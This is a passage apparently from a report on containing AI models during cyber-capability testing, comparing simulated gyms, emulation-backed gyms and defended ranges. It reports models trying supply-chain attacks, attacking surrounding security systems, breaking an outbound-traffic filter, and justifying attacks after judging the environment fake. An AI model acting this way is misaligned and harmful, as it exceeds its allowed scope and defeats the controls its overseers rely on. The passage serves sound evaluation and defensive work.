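AISI promised to make three changes before resuming the high-risk tests it had paused. It would control internet access more finely and require a reason for granting it, monitor tests as they ran so it could block actions outside their scope, and design tests assuming that a model might exceed its instructions. On October 1, AISI reported that it had made these changes with support from the NCSC.

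Instructions alone are a weak form of containment. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues recreated similar situations in a simulation with no access to real systems (*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of samples, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the ten scenarios that most often provoked such attacks, the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope. The most severe behavior fell from 26 of 50 samples to 4 of 49, a large improvement but still far too often for a test connected to the internet. In *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate likewise advises testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

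OpenAI's simulated test ranked the two models in the opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The two tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so good behavior in one test is a poor reason to relax containment in another.

A purely simulated gym avoids most of this risk because its attacks never touch a real machine. Some risk remains if the model can also run ordinary code, such as a program it writes to play the game. The evaluator then has to isolate the computer that runs the code.

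In Souly and colleagues' method, another language model generates the response to each command, so the tested model can enter any command without touching a real machine. This works for studying what a model tries to do, but it measures hacking skill poorly because the simulating model predicts whether an exploit would work instead of running it.

The model they tested also noticed that parts of the environment were fake and sometimes used this to justify an attack. In one run, it dismissed a 64-character string as synthetic after miscounting it as 63. A model that knows a gym's network is fake may not bother to hide, which would make it look less stealthy than it is.

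The safety advantage of gyms shrinks as they become more realistic. Once a model writes working exploits and runs them on real software, the evaluator needs the same network controls and monitoring as on a range. Isolation is also becoming less reliable. In an OpenAI test of software similar to components of its internal systems, GPT-6 Astra broke 10 of 22 targets, including one of three programs that filter outgoing traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol broke one target in total. OpenAI has further layers of protection behind these components, but the result is a reason not to rely on any single barrier.

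Ranges do not need open internet access. AISI disabled it for Zero Energy, and Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra without it. The need for containment is a good reason to use simulation for frequent, early checks, but it does not justify replacing a well-isolated range with simulation when a release decision depends on the result.

| Environment | Decisions it can inform | Calibration needed | Decisions it cannot support alone | Containment |
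|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract gym | Whether to test a new version on a range sooner; which automated defenders to try there | Known differences between past models; real alert rates and action times | Whether a model has crossed the Critical threshold; whether it can go without safeguards | Little risk if the model's own tools are isolated |
| Emulation-backed gym | Whether to restrict access because a model can chain known attacks past a security product | Realistic product settings; human completion times; results from an older model | Whether a model can find unknown flaws, if the menu supplies the exploits | Network isolation and live monitoring |
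| Defended range | Whether to plan for attacks on networks with security teams; how strict access and monitoring should be at release | Several defenders of known strength; simulated users; runs with and without defenders | Whether a model would fail against other networks or with more time | Network isolation, live monitoring and protection for the defender's machine |
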